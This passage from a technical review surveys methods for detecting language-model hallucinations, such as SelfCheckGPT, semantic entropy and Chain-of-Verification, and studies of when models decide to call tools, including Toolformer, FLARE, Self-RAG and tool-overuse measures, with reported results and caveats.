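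An earlier method, self-consistency, used the same idea to choose answers. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) has a model reason through a problem several times and takes the most common final answer. This needs no extra training or labelled data, and it improved results for all four models in the study. But the method always chooses an answer, even when every candidate is wrong, so a factuality check still has to decide whether to trust the chosen one.

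### SelfCheckGPT

Manakul and colleagues designed their check for systems like ChatGPT that returned text but no token probabilities. They had GPT-3 write Wikipedia-style passages on 238 subjects, mostly people, at temperature 0. For each subject they drew 20 more passages at temperature 1. They then took the original passage one sentence at a time and measured how well the other 20 supported it, in five ways:

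- BERTScore, a measure of how similar two sentences are, finds the closest match to the sentence in each of the 20 passages. Poor matches make the sentence suspect.
- A question-answering system writes multiple-choice questions about the sentence, then answers them from the original passage and from each of the others. The score rises with the share of answers that differ.
- A word count over all the passages finds the rarest word in the sentence. A name that occurs only once is probably an invention.
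- A small model for natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text implies or contradicts another, estimates how likely each passage is to contradict the sentence.
- A language model reads each passage and answers Yes or No to whether it supports the sentence. Yes counts as 0 and No as 1, so a sentence that 15 of the 20 passages support scores 0.25.

Human annotators labelled all 1,908 sentences in the original passages and found 27.0% accurate, 33.1% partly wrong and 39.9% entirely invented. The first two columns of the table show the area under the precision-recall curve, as a percentage. For false sentences, precision is the share of flagged sentences that are false, recall is the share of false sentences that the check flags, and the area is the average precision over all levels of recall. Guessing scores 73.0 because 73% of the sentences are false. The last column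 gives the correlation, multiplied by 100, between the check's score for a whole passage and the annotators' score.

| Method | Finding false sentences | Finding true sentences | Correlation for passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 73.0 | 27.0 | – |
| GPT-3's average token probability | 83.2 | 54.0 | 57.0 |
| BERTScore | 82.0 | 44.2 | 58.2 |
| Question answering | 84.3 | 48.1 | 61.1 |
| Rarest word | 85.6 | 58.5 | 64.7 |
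| NLI model | 92.5 | 66.1 | 74.1 |
| Yes/No prompt | 93.4 | 67.1 | 78.3 |
| Yes/No prompt, with Wikipedia text in place of samples | 93.6 | 73.1 | 85.9 |

The NLI model and the Yes/No prompt clearly beat GPT-3's own token probabilities, although they used only text. Replacing the 20 samples with the opening paragraph of the subject's Wikipedia article raised the correlation from 78.3 to 85.9 (last row). The difference was larger on a harder test, finding the entirely invented sentences in passages that were not entirely invented. There the Yes/No prompt scored 53.2 with samples and 65.3 with Wikipedia, against 29.7 for guessing.

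In the best results, ChatGPT compared the passages that GPT-3 had written. With four samples, the correlation was 76.5 when ChatGPT did the comparing and 73.1 when GPT-3 did, so GPT-3 could check its own text nearly as well. The first four samples provided most of the benefit, which matters because checking an average passage of eight sentences with the Yes/No prompt takes 20 extra passages and about 160 comparisons.

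### Semantic entropy

For questions with short answers, researchers can look at how the samples spread over different meanings. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced semantic entropy for this purpose. Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is, but calculating it over exact wordings exaggerates a model's uncertainty. In the paper's example, a model asked for the capital of France gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 when these are treated as three different answers, but 0.33 when the two versions of Paris are combined into one answer with a probability of 0.9.

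The program groups two answers if each implies the other in the context of the question. Both directions are needed because "He was born in Lyon" implies "He was born in France", but not the reverse. Kuhn and colleagues used a small NLI model to test for implication. They labelled 300 outputs by hand and found that the model was right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA, a set of questions about a supplied passage.

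Semantic entropy is the sum of −p ln p over all the groups, measured in nats, where p is each group's share of the probability. Researchers without access to token probabilities can use each group's share of the samples for p, which is the "discrete" version of the method.

Suppose someone asks a model ten times when a certain bridge opened, and the answers are 1932 six times, 1934 three times and 1937 once. The entropy is

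−0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.3 ln 0.3 − 0.1 ln 0.1 ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats.

Ten different answers would give an entropy of ln 10, or about 2.30 nats, and ten matching answers would give 0. A simpler score is the share of samples that match the most common answer, which *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) uses to set training targets. That score is 0.6 here. It would stay the same if the other four samples all named different years, but the entropy would rise to 1.23 nats.

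Now suppose the bridge opened in 1932 and the model answers 1934 all ten times. There is only one group, so p is 1 and the entropy is 0, as it would be for ten correct answers. The method's main weakness is that it can detect an error only if the model's answers vary.

Many wrong answers change when the model is asked the same question again. Kuhn and colleagues sampled ten answers per question from the 30-billion-parameter version of OPT, an open base model, and grouped them by meaning. On TriviaQA the answers fell into 3.89 groups on average when the model was wrong and 1.89 when it was right. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA, compared with 0.79 and 0.66 for counting the groups. The method worked best on TriviaQA at a temperature of 0.5, because lower temperatures produce fewer alternative answers and higher ones make the answers worse.

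Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, tested the method on chat models that answered in full sentences. They also narrowed the claim, saying the method is meant to detect "confabulations", which are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the incorrect G12D.

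Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790. The average was 0.691 for entropy over exact wordings, 0.698 for P(True), and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's activations. P(True) did worse than semantic entropy even though its prompt included the same samples and up to 20 examples marked true or false. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that models are better at "knowing what they don't know" than Kadavath and colleagues had argued. However, the information is spread over many replies, and a separate program has to extract it.

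Grouping can also go wrong. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes answered "1 October 1998" and sometimes "1998". The program put these answers in different groups and flagged a correct answer as a confabulation.

### Chain-of-Verification

Asking a model the same question again may produce the same mistake. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, had the model ask itself different questions. The model drafts an answer, writes questions that would check the facts in the draft, answers those questions, and then writes a corrected version. In one example, ChatGPT included Hillary Clinton in a list of politicians born in New York. When asked separately where she was born, it answered Chicago.

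The model tends to repeat the draft's errors if the draft is still in the prompt when it answers the checking questions. The researchers therefore compared four versions of the method. In the joint version, the model writes and answers the questions in one go, with the draft in the prompt. In the two-step version, it answers all the questions in a new prompt that leaves out the draft. In the factored version, it answers each question in a separate prompt. The last version adds a separate step in which the model compares each answer with the draft before rewriting it.

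The model was Llama 65B, an open base model. In the two list tasks, it had to list names that fit a description, such as politicians born in Boston. Precision is the share of listed names that were correct. F1 combines precision with the share of the correct answers that the model found. For biographies, an automatic fact-checker estimated the percentage of facts that were supported.

| Version | Easier lists, precision | Harder lists, precision | Questions with several answers, F1 | Biographies, facts supported | Facts per biography |
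|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.39 | 55.9% | 16.6 |
| Joint | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 60.8% | 12.8 |
| Two-step | 0.36 | 0.21 | – | – | – |
| Factored | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 63.7% | 11.7 |
| Factored, with comparison | – | – | – | 71.4% | 12.3 |

Hiding the draft helped on every task. It raised precision on the harder lists from 0.15 to 0.21 or 0.22, but the gain on biographies was only 2.9 points. Comparing each answer with the draft in a separate step added another 7.7 points, so on long text this step helped more than hiding the draft. The list tasks had only 56 and 55 questions, too few to tell whether the two-step or the factored version is better.

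A model could also raise its precision just by writing less. On the easier lists, the two-step version cut wrong names from 2.95 to 0.68 per question, but it lost about a third of the right ones (0.59 to 0.38). For the biographies, multiplying the percentages by the number of facts suggests that supported facts fell only from about 9.3 to 8.8 per biography, while unsupported ones fell from 7.3 to 3.5.

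Dhuliawala and colleagues also report that only about 17% of the names in the draft lists were right, while the model answered about 70% of the individual checking questions correctly. The gap suggests that the model often had the relevant fact but failed to use it when writing the list. It doesn't measure improvement on the same task, because the two figures come from different questions.

The wording of the checking questions also made some difference. On the harder lists, the factored version had a precision of 0.22 with open questions and 0.19 with yes/no questions that contained the claim. In a few examples, the researchers saw ChatGPT agree with the claims in yes/no questions whether the claims were right or wrong. An open question such as "Where was she born?" doesn't state a claim for the model to agree with.

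Chain-of-Verification still relies on what the model has learned. If the model has learned the wrong birthplace for a politician, it can include her in a list of politicians born there and then confirm the mistake when asked about her separately. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that, without outside data, the method may also confirm incorrect answers in engineering, where answers depend on detailed and often updated information.

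### How often errors repeat

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied these repeated mistakes in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They took a model's answer at temperature 0 and drew 15 more at temperature 0.5. If the first answer was wrong and all 15 samples meant the same thing, they called the error self-consistent.

In tests of nine Qwen and Llama models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about the same number of self-consistent errors or slightly more. A larger model therefore makes fewer mistakes overall, but a consistency check misses a greater share of them.

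The researchers then tested several detectors on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using TriviaQA and the science questions of SciQ. The wrong answers were all self-consistent errors in one test and all errors that varied in the other. They trained the probe on one question set and tested it on the other. The table gives the AUROC, averaged over the models and question sets.

| Detector | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
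|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Probe, plus a second probe on another model | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Among the methods that need no training, semantic entropy was the best at detecting errors that vary between samples, but it did no better than guessing on self-consistent errors, where the samples agree. Both results follow partly from the design, since the researchers sorted the errors by whether the samples agreed, which is what semantic entropy measures. P(True) and the probe also did worse on self-consistent errors, though they stayed above chance on average. Their results are more informative because the way these errors are defined doesn't guarantee that either method will fail on them.

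Other studies have measured how often models are wrong with high certainty. *HACK* (2025) found that, when models answered incorrectly despite knowing the answer, 9% to 43% of the errors came with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) found that, in one setting, about 20% of a Mistral model's hallucinations were above the certainty threshold, and it gives examples with both high token probability and low semantic entropy. These results show that confident errors are common even when the model has the right answer available, but the percentages are not exact miss rates for consistency checks, because some of the certainty measures use token probabilities instead of repeated samples.

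### Longer answers and newer models

A paragraph makes many claims, so two samples can agree on some and differ on others. They may also cover different topics. If one biography describes a person's family and the next describes her career, the difference is not evidence of whether either is true.

To get around this, Farquhar and colleagues split each biography into single claims and had a language model write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4, which had written the biographies, then gave three new answers to every question, and the researchers calculated the discrete semantic entropy over these answers and the original claim. On 150 claims about 21 people, this method detected false claims better than P(True) or asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true. However, if a system withheld at least the most suspect 20% of claims, the remaining answers were slightly more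 accurate with P(True).

The method needs many extra calls to the model. These biographies contained about seven claims each, so with three questions per claim and three answers per question, checking one biography would take 63 new answers. *SeSE* (2025) also notes that the procedure adds assumptions and needs more computation as the number of samples grows.

*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) compared ways of scoring long answers across several models and question sets. Simply checking whether each sampled response implies a claim worked as well as or better than more complex methods of scoring claims. Scoring single claims generally worked better than scoring whole sentences, presumably because a sentence can be half true. Using the scores to shape the final answer also made long answers considerably more factual.

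Another way to save money is to avoid repeated sampling altogether. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes semantic entropy probes, which Kossen and colleagues designed in 2024 to provide a similar signal more cheaply. But even a probe that predicted semantic entropy perfectly would give a low score to a false answer that the model keeps repeating, so it would miss the same errors as repeated sampling.

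Long answers are also harder to check, because each sentence builds on the ones before it. Chakrabarti (2026) studied false claims in long answers from Qwen3 models in a single-author preprint, *Reliability Scales Inversely*. In the smallest model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be false after a false claim as after a true one. In the 8-billion-parameter model, it was 1.71 times as likely. Semantic entropy was also 28% to 34% lower on false claims that directly followed another false claim than on the first in a run. There were 10,900 of these later false claims and 2,858 first ones.

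A plausible explanation is that once a model has written that a chemist won a prize she never won, the false statement makes a matching year and citation more predictable. The comparison shows that the warning gets weaker, but it covers only false claims, and a detector's accuracy also depends on how true claims score. Asking about each claim in a fresh prompt, as Farquhar and colleagues did, might reduce the problem because the prompt leaves out the earlier false statement. *IUQ* (2026) instead lowers the trust placed in claims that follow an inconsistent one, which worked best when the effect faded with distance.

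*BEACON* (2026) reports less favourable results, with an AUROC of 0.60 for semantic entropy and 0.58 for approximations of SelfCheckGPT. The best run of the paper's own detector, which combines semantic entropy with 30 other features, reached 0.82. The benchmark is also the paper's own, so the gap may be smaller elsewhere. Even so, the low scores are a reason to test a consistency check on the intended task before relying on it.

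### When asking directly works better

Asking a model whether its answer is true takes one short extra call, so it uses much less compute than drawing ten or twenty samples. It can also catch errors that sampling can't. In the study by Tan and colleagues, P(True) beat semantic entropy on self-consistent errors in seven of eight tests, but lost in all eight on errors that varied between samples.

The better method therefore depends on the mix of errors. AUROC over a mixture of errors is roughly the average of the AUROCs for each type, weighted by how common each type is. Based on the averages in the table above, P(True) would do better than semantic entropy once about a third of a model's errors were self-consistent. This threshold is rough because it comes from four fairly small models and two sets of short questions. Self-consistent errors make up a greater share of larger models' errors,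 which should gradually favour P(True). Farquhar and colleagues found tentative evidence of this in 2024, when P(True) seemed to improve with model size while semantic entropy stayed about level.

The evidence on stated confidence is also mixed. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* cites Lyu and colleagues (2025), who found that agreement between samples was often better calibrated than stated confidence and better at separating right from wrong answers. In 2023, Tian and colleagues had found that ChatGPT's stated confidence was better calibrated than sample agreement on trivia questions. *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* (2025) cites earlier proposals to combine the two measures. Combining them makes sense because they fail in different places, though it requires as much compute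 as the sampling it includes.

### What agreement shows about truth

Disagreement among a model's answers is better evidence of error than agreement is of correctness. If a question has only one right answer and ten samples split 6, 3 and 1 among three different answers, at most six of them can be right. If all ten agree, they could still all be wrong. Disagreement doesn't imply error when a question has several right answers. A model asked to name a politician born in Boston could give ten different names and be right every time.

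Agreement also depends on settings unrelated to truth. Lowering the temperature makes a model's answers more alike but doesn't change what the model has learned. The samples are also not independent, because they all come from the same model. If its training included a popular misconception, every sample may repeat it. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method doesn't help when a model is systematically wrong.

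A different model is more likely to expose self-consistent errors, where a model keeps giving the same wrong answer. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong. This is why adding a probe on a second model helped Tan and colleagues most with self-consistent errors. Agreement between two models still doesn't prove that a statement is true, since both may have learned the same misconception from similar text.

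## Tool use: testing whether a model knows when it needs help

Developers connect language models to tools such as search engines, calculators and programs that run code, so the models don't have to rely only on what they learned in training. The model requests a tool by writing a short command. A program then carries out the command and adds the result to the prompt before the model continues. A model that chooses and takes steps like these is called an agent. If the tool fetches documents for the model to use in its answer, the method is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

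Whether a model should ask for help depends on how likely it is to succeed alone, which is what P(IK) predicts. Tool use also lets researchers study how well a model judges this, by watching what it does instead of asking how confident it is. The results are harder to interpret, though, because they also depend on the tool.

### When a call is worth its cost

Suppose a model loses 10 points for a wrong answer and 1 point for calling a tool, and is right 95% of the time when it uses the tool. Calling the tool then loses 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.5 points on average. If the model has a chance p of being right without the tool, answering from memory loses 10 × (1 − p) points on average. Calling the tool therefore loses fewer points when p is below 85%. More generally, if a wrong answer loses L points, a tool call loses c points and the model's accuracy with the tool is a, calling the tool is better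 when p < a − c/L.

A model that is right 70% of the time but believes it is right 90% of the time expects a penalty of 1.0 for answering alone, so it skips the tool call. Its true expected penalty is 3.0, twice what it would have been with the tool. Underconfidence can also do harm. A model that is right 95% of the time but believes it is right 80% of the time makes the call and takes a penalty of 1.5 instead of an expected 0.5. An error in confidence does no harm if the model's believed and true accuracy are on the same side of the threshold, so the first model would lose nothing by believing it is right 80% of the time.

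A model also benefits from knowing which questions are hard. Suppose its 70% accuracy comes from two equally common kinds of question, one it always gets right and one it gets right 40% of the time. If it can't tell them apart, it should call the tool every time, at a cost of 1.5 per question. Telling them apart reduces the average cost to 0.75, because the model can answer the easy questions from memory and call the tool only for the hard ones.

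Whether a model calls a tool too often depends on the penalty for each call. At a penalty of 0.1, the threshold rises to 94%, and asking for help with almost everything may be sensible. The tool's accuracy can also vary between questions. If a search engine has nothing on an obscure village, searching gains little, even when the model can't answer the question itself. The decision to call should therefore depend on the tool's chance of success as well as the model's own.

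### Learning which calls help

In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) trained an early tool-using model from GPT-J, an open model with 6.7 billion parameters. Its five tools let it do arithmetic, check the date, translate text into English, search Wikipedia and put factual questions to another language model. Given a handful of human-written examples for each tool, GPT-J processed a large collection of web text and proposed tool calls wherever it assigned a high enough probability to starting one. In a sentence about the Nile, for example, it proposed a call asking for the river's length just before the figure appeared. The researchers ran the proposed calls and kept those whose results made the following text easier for GPT-J to predict.

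They measured this with the model's loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the text that actually follows:

L = −Σ wₜ ln pₜ

Here pₜ is the probability of each following token, and wₜ is a weight. The weights add up to 1 and shrink to zero after five tokens, so a call has to help with the text right after it. The researchers kept a call if

min(L with no call, L with the call but no result) − L with the call and its result ≥ τ

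where τ is a margin that they set for each tool. The minimum is there because the wording of a call can help by itself. A question about who publishes a journal already suggests that a publisher's name is coming, so the result must add something more. With a margin of 1, a call would pass if it raised the probability of each of the next five tokens from 0.2 to 0.6, which lowers the loss by ln 3, or about 1.10.

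The question about the Nile lowered the loss by 2.08. But the filter isn't perfect, since a Wikipedia search prompted by the slogan "catch this fast train to success" returned irrelevant text about a song and still lowered the loss by 0.92. It is also wasteful for some tools. At a margin of 1, it kept 60,974 Wikipedia searches but only 994 calculations.

This process is self-evaluation only indirectly, because the model never states a verdict. GPT-J wrote the calls and its own probabilities determined which were useful, but the filter also needs the real continuation of the text, written by somebody else, as an answer key. The researchers then trained GPT-J on the text with the surviving calls inserted, which taught it to call tools where its predictions had been poor and a tool had improved them. These training examples therefore depend on what this particular model can and can't predict.

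In the main experiments, the trained model called a tool whenever the token that starts a call was among its ten most probable next tokens. It therefore used the calculator on 97.9% of mathematics problems. Accuracy on one set of problems rose from 14.8% with tools disabled to 40.4%, but because the model almost always made a call, these results show little about whether it can tell when it needs a tool.

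Schick and colleagues also tested stricter settings on T-REx, where the model completes factual statements, and WebQS, a set of general-knowledge questions.

| When the model makes a call | T-REx: share with a call | T-REx: accuracy | T-REx: accuracy where it made no call | WebQS: share with a call | WebQS: accuracy | WebQS: accuracy where it made no call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 34.9% | 34.9% | 0% | 18.9% | 18.9% |
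| A call is the most probable next step | 40.3% | 47.8% | 44.3% | 8.5% | 19.3% | 19.9% |
| A call is in the top 3 | 82.8% | 52.9% | 29.0% | 99.3% | 26.3% | 6.6% |
| A call is in the top 10 | 98.1% | 53.5% | 22.5% | 100% | 26.3% | – |

The second row shows that the model had some awareness of when it needed help. On T-REx, it was right on 44.3% of the statements it completed alone, compared with 34.9% of all statements when tools were disabled. These figures imply that it would have got only about 21% right without help on the statements where it called the tool. With the tool, it got 53.0% of those right.

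But the model called tools too rarely at this setting. On WebQS, it used one for only 8.5% of the questions, and accuracy rose by seven points when it made calls on nearly all of them. A model can sort questions by need and still set the wrong threshold for calling a tool, just as its confidence can rank answers well and be badly calibrated. At looser settings, the model no longer sorted questions by need. Schick and colleagues add that the decision often depended on the exact wording of the input and didn't take into account how much computation a call required.

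### Searching when the next sentence is uncertain

*Active Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced FLARE, a method that uses low token probabilities to decide when to search and needs no extra training. The model first drafts its next sentence. If every token in the draft has a probability above a threshold, the system keeps the sentence. Otherwise, the system searches for documents, and the model rewrites the sentence with those documents in the prompt.

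FLARE also uses the draft as the search query, which is risky if the draft contains a mistake. In the paper's example, the model writes that Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania, but he attended the University of Delaware. FLARE can remove the uncertain words from the query or turn them into a question, such as "Which university did Joe Biden attend?"

The method assumes that a low probability indicates missing knowledge. Jiang and colleagues cite Kadavath and colleagues, among others, for this assumption but didn't check it on the model they used, OpenAI's text-davinci-003. Token probabilities also depend on wording. If each token in a 20-token sentence had an independent 5% chance of falling below the threshold because of wording alone, about 64% of such sentences would trigger a search, even when the model had all the knowledge it needed. The method would also miss confident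 mistakes, because none of their tokens would fall below the threshold.

The researchers compared FLARE with several fixed retrieval schedules on datasets including 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions require two facts from Wikipedia, and StrategyQA, which has yes/no questions such as "Would a pear sink in water?"

| When the system searches | 2WikiMultihopQA | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 28.2% | 72.9% |
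| Once, at the start | 39.4% | 68.6% |
| Every 16 tokens | 43.2% | 71.2% |
| Every sentence, using the previous sentence as the query | 39.0% | 71.0% |
| When the next sentence is uncertain (FLARE) | 51.0% | 77.3% |

On 2WikiMultihopQA, most of the improvement came from better queries. When the system searched at every sentence, using the drafted next sentence as the query gave 48.8% accuracy, almost ten points more than using the previous sentence. Accuracy levelled off once the system searched for about 60% of sentences, so the confidence threshold mainly avoided unnecessary searches.

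The StrategyQA results are better evidence that timing matters. Every fixed schedule did worse than not searching at all, while FLARE did better. When the researchers varied the threshold, accuracy fell once the system searched for more than half the sentences, probably because the extra documents disrupted reasoning the model could have done alone. FLARE's queries also differed from those of the fixed schedules, so we can't attribute its whole lead to timing.

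Jiang and colleagues also used instructions and examples to have the model trigger searches itself, but this reached only 42.4% on 2WikiMultihopQA. FLARE gave no significant gain on two other tests, one with short conversational replies and one with open-ended questions. Some systems published since *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2023) avoid deciding mid-answer whether to search. *Evolve* (2026), for example, describes a system for small models that retrieves all its material before it starts writing.

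### Learning the decision from another model

Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-RAG*, trained two Llama 2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, to write judgements into their own output as special tokens. There are four kinds:

- Retrieval tokens indicate whether the next sentence needs documents, doesn't need them, or can use those already found.
- Relevance tokens indicate whether a document helps with the request.
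- Support tokens indicate whether a document backs up the model's sentence fully, partly or not at all.
- Usefulness tokens rate the whole reply from 1 to 5.

When the system retrieves documents, the model writes a candidate sentence for each one. The system ranks the candidates by their probability and the model's scores for relevance, support and usefulness. Because it chooses among sentences without revising them, this isn't self-correction, as rewriting a draft after feedback from a tool would be.

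The researchers collected several thousand judgements of each kind from GPT-4 and used them to train a separate copy of Llama 2 7B as a critic. The critic agreed with GPT-4 on 93.8% of retrieval labels and 93.5% of support labels, but only 80.2% of relevance labels and 73.5% of usefulness labels. The critic then added tokens to about 146,000 training examples, and the final models learned to produce the tokens without it.

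The origin of the labels matters most for the retrieval tokens. GPT-4 judged whether documents from the web would improve the response, but nobody checked whether Llama 2 already had the information. A model that had memorised a fact would get the same label as one that had never seen it, so the retrieval tokens teach the model which kinds of request tend to benefit from documents. The support tokens are closer to self-evaluation because the model compares its own sentence with a document, but it can do this without knowing the limits of its memory.

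The training helped. The 7-billion-parameter Self-RAG model correctly answered 54.9% of questions about obscure subjects, compared with 48.7% for a Llama 2 model that had the same training examples and access to documents but no special tokens. On a test of long answers with citations, Self-RAG's citation precision was 66.9% and the Llama 2 model's was 5.0%. *Bridging the Long-Tail Gap* (2026) still uses Self-RAG as a strong baseline.

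Other details suggest that the model mainly learned to follow its sources. On two sets of trivia questions, only 2% of its correct answers were missing from the documents it retrieved, compared with 15% to 20% for three other models. The researchers also encouraged it to search by having the system retrieve documents on most tasks whenever the model gave "yes" more than a 20% share of the probability, and every time on the citation test.

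In *SMARTCAL*, Shen, Zhu and Chen (2024) also relied on a stronger model for advice, but they studied confidence in the choice of tool. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B on questions about obscure subjects. On one set of questions, the models misused a tool in over 20% of their reasoning steps on average. More than 90% of the models' stated confidence scores fell in ranges where confidence was higher than accuracy. This result is hard to interpret because it compares confidence in the choice of tool with the accuracy of the final answer. A model that is rightly sure it should search can still look overconfident if the search finds nothing.

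SMARTCAL has three stages. First, GPT-4-turbo judges whether a question can be answered from memory and which tools are relevant. The researchers call this self-evaluation, although a separate model does the judging. Next, they run the tool-using model on held-out questions and record how often it was right at each level of confidence. Finally, a version of GPT-3.5 uses this record to correct the tool-using model's stated confidence on new questions.

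Shen and colleagues added these stages to two existing tool-use methods, DSP and ART. Average accuracy rose from 41.9% to 51.5% with DSP and from 45.4% to 53.0% with ART. The average calibration error (ECE) with ART fell from 0.264 to 0.207.

They also tested the parts separately on one set of questions. GPT-4-turbo's advice raised accuracy by 2.9 points on average and reduced calibration error by 22%. The record of past accuracy had no effect on accuracy but reduced calibration error by 39%. Both parts used information from outside the tool-using model, so these improvements don't show that it became better at judging itself.

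### Counting unnecessary calls

To find out whether a model needed a tool, researchers can check whether it succeeds without one. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *SMART*, had two open models solve the school mathematics problems in GSM8K with and without tools. They defined the tool overuse rate as

O = α × β

where α is the share of all questions that the model gets right without tools, and β is the share of those for which it uses a tool when one is available. If a model can solve 80 of 100 problems alone and uses a tool on 40 of those 80, then α is 0.8, β is 0.5 and the overuse rate is 40%.

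The rate was 66.2% for Llama 3.1 8B and 30.3% for Mistral 7B. Mistral's rate is lower partly because it is weaker at mathematics, and a model can't overuse tools on problems it can't solve without them. Dividing each rate by the model's accuracy without tools gives an estimate of β, which is about 80% for Llama and 60% for Mistral.

Overuse is not always a mistake. Under the costs in the earlier example, a model with an 80% chance of solving every problem should call the tool every time. Its overuse rate would be 80%, although every decision was right. The rate depends on whether the model's own answer would have been correct, which the model doesn't know when it decides. Unnecessary calls are harder to defend when they bring little benefit and take a long time. Qian and colleagues gave two agent systems built on GPT models 50 problems that needed no tools. One made 44 tool calls and the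 other made 16, and both were about ten times slower than GPT alone.

To reduce tool overuse, the researchers built a training set covering mathematics, facts that change over time, and requests where the model has to ask what the user wants. They describe it as having more than 3,000 questions, but their breakdown lists 4,955 for training and 600 for testing. Each question combines steps that a model should manage alone with steps that need a tool. GPT-4o divided the questions into steps, marked the steps that needed a tool, and wrote a reason for each decision. The researchers then trained several Llama and Mistral models on the results.

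The table shows accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B, with the average number of calls per question in brackets. The training did not include GSM8K or MINTQA, which is a set of questions about new or little-known facts.

| Test | Without tools | Free to use tools | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 53.0% | 51.0% (1.93) | 54.8% (0.88) |
| Changing facts | 26.0% | 56.0% (2.05) | 67.0% (1.05) |
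| GSM8K | 82.3% | 83.2% (2.53) | 83.4% (0.76) |
| MINTQA | 12.4% | 16.5% (4.03) | 29.9% (1.06) |

The trained model made far fewer tool calls without losing accuracy on any of these tests. On GSM8K, its overuse rate fell from 66.2% to 37.8%. But on the harder mathematics questions, the rate hardly changed (35.6% to 35.2%), and a larger Mistral model lost more than six points of accuracy after the training.

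Qian and colleagues report that training reduced tool use by 24% and raised performance by 37% on average across models and domains. The results differed by domain, and many of the largest gains were on requests with missing details, where four of the five trained models asked the user more questions than before.

The results on changing facts also have a simpler explanation than better self-knowledge. The three trained Mistral models averaged 1.00 search per question, which is efficient because such questions usually need one search. But a model could get the same result by searching once whenever a question concerns current events. GPT-4o's labels would encourage this, because they mark what language models generally find difficult rather than what each trained model had got wrong.

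### Reading the decision from activations

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Tool Use in Large Language Models with Meta-Cognition Trigger*, looked inside the model for a signal that it needs a tool. Their method, MeCo, prompts the model to say whether a request needs a tool, answering Yes or No with a short explanation. A probe then uses the model's activations to score the first word of the answer. Correct Yes answers tend to score higher than incorrect ones, while correct No answers tend to score lower than incorrect ones, so the system can use a separate threshold for each word to decide whether to trust the answer.

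To make the probe, the researchers gave the model example requests and replies with instructions to show either strong or weak awareness of its abilities. They then found the main direction in which the model's activations differed between the two instructions. The probe distinguished the instructions almost perfectly, but that accuracy doesn't measure whether the model's decisions about tools were right.

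They tested the decisions on Metatool, an existing set of 1,040 requests, and on a new set of questions for retrieval. The table compares three methods: using the model's Yes or No directly, setting a threshold on the probability of Yes, and using the probe. The prompts gave no guidance on when to use tools.

| Test and model | Yes or No at face value | Threshold on the probability of Yes | Probe |
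|---|---|---|---|
| Metatool, Llama 3 8B | 58.3% | 62.7% | 74.0% |
| Metatool, Llama 3 8B after training on tool decisions | 80.8% | 80.8% | 82.3% |
| Metatool, Mistral 7B | 68.5% | 73.1% | 74.7% |
| Retrieval, Llama 3 8B | 63.0% | 75.0% | 76.0% |
| Retrieval, Mistral 7B | 84.0% | 84.0% | 86.0% |

The probe was more accurate than the other methods in all five rows, but it had a large advantage over the probability threshold only for the untrained Llama model on Metatool. That advantage shrank from 11.3 points to 1.5 when the prompt explained why a model might need tools and included five examples. For Llama on the retrieval questions, the threshold alone gave 12 of the 13 points gained. Llama's probabilities already separated the questions fairly well, but its default answers used the wrong cutoff.

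Guidance in the prompt mattered even more for GPT-4-turbo, which scored 84.4% on Metatool with it and 61.3% without. Scores therefore seem to depend largely on whether the model applies the benchmark's criteria for when a tool is appropriate.

Both tests use the same labels for every model, which is a particular problem for retrieval. Half of the retrieval questions concern common knowledge, such as that the Earth orbits the Sun, and the other half concern recent news. A program could do well by recognising news, without using any information about the model. A model can also lose points for knowing more. GPT-4-turbo scored 84%, two points below the older GPT-3.5-turbo, and Li and colleagues explain that the newer model searched less often because its knowledge was more recent. If it knew the answers, it was right not to search. The researchers didn't measure whether better decisions led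 to better final answers.

### Separating self-knowledge from other gains

A model can raise its task score by writing better search queries, reading the results more carefully, practising on similar questions or learning which topics usually need a tool. None of these requires knowledge of what the model can do without help.

One way to test how well a model chooses when to call a tool is to compare its accuracy with that from the same number of calls made at random. The Toolformer results allow a rough comparison. On T-REx, accuracy was 34.9% with no calls and 53.5% with calls on nearly every statement, so calls on a random 40.3% of statements should give about 42.5%. When the model chose which 40.3% to make calls on, accuracy was 47.8%, clearly better than chance.

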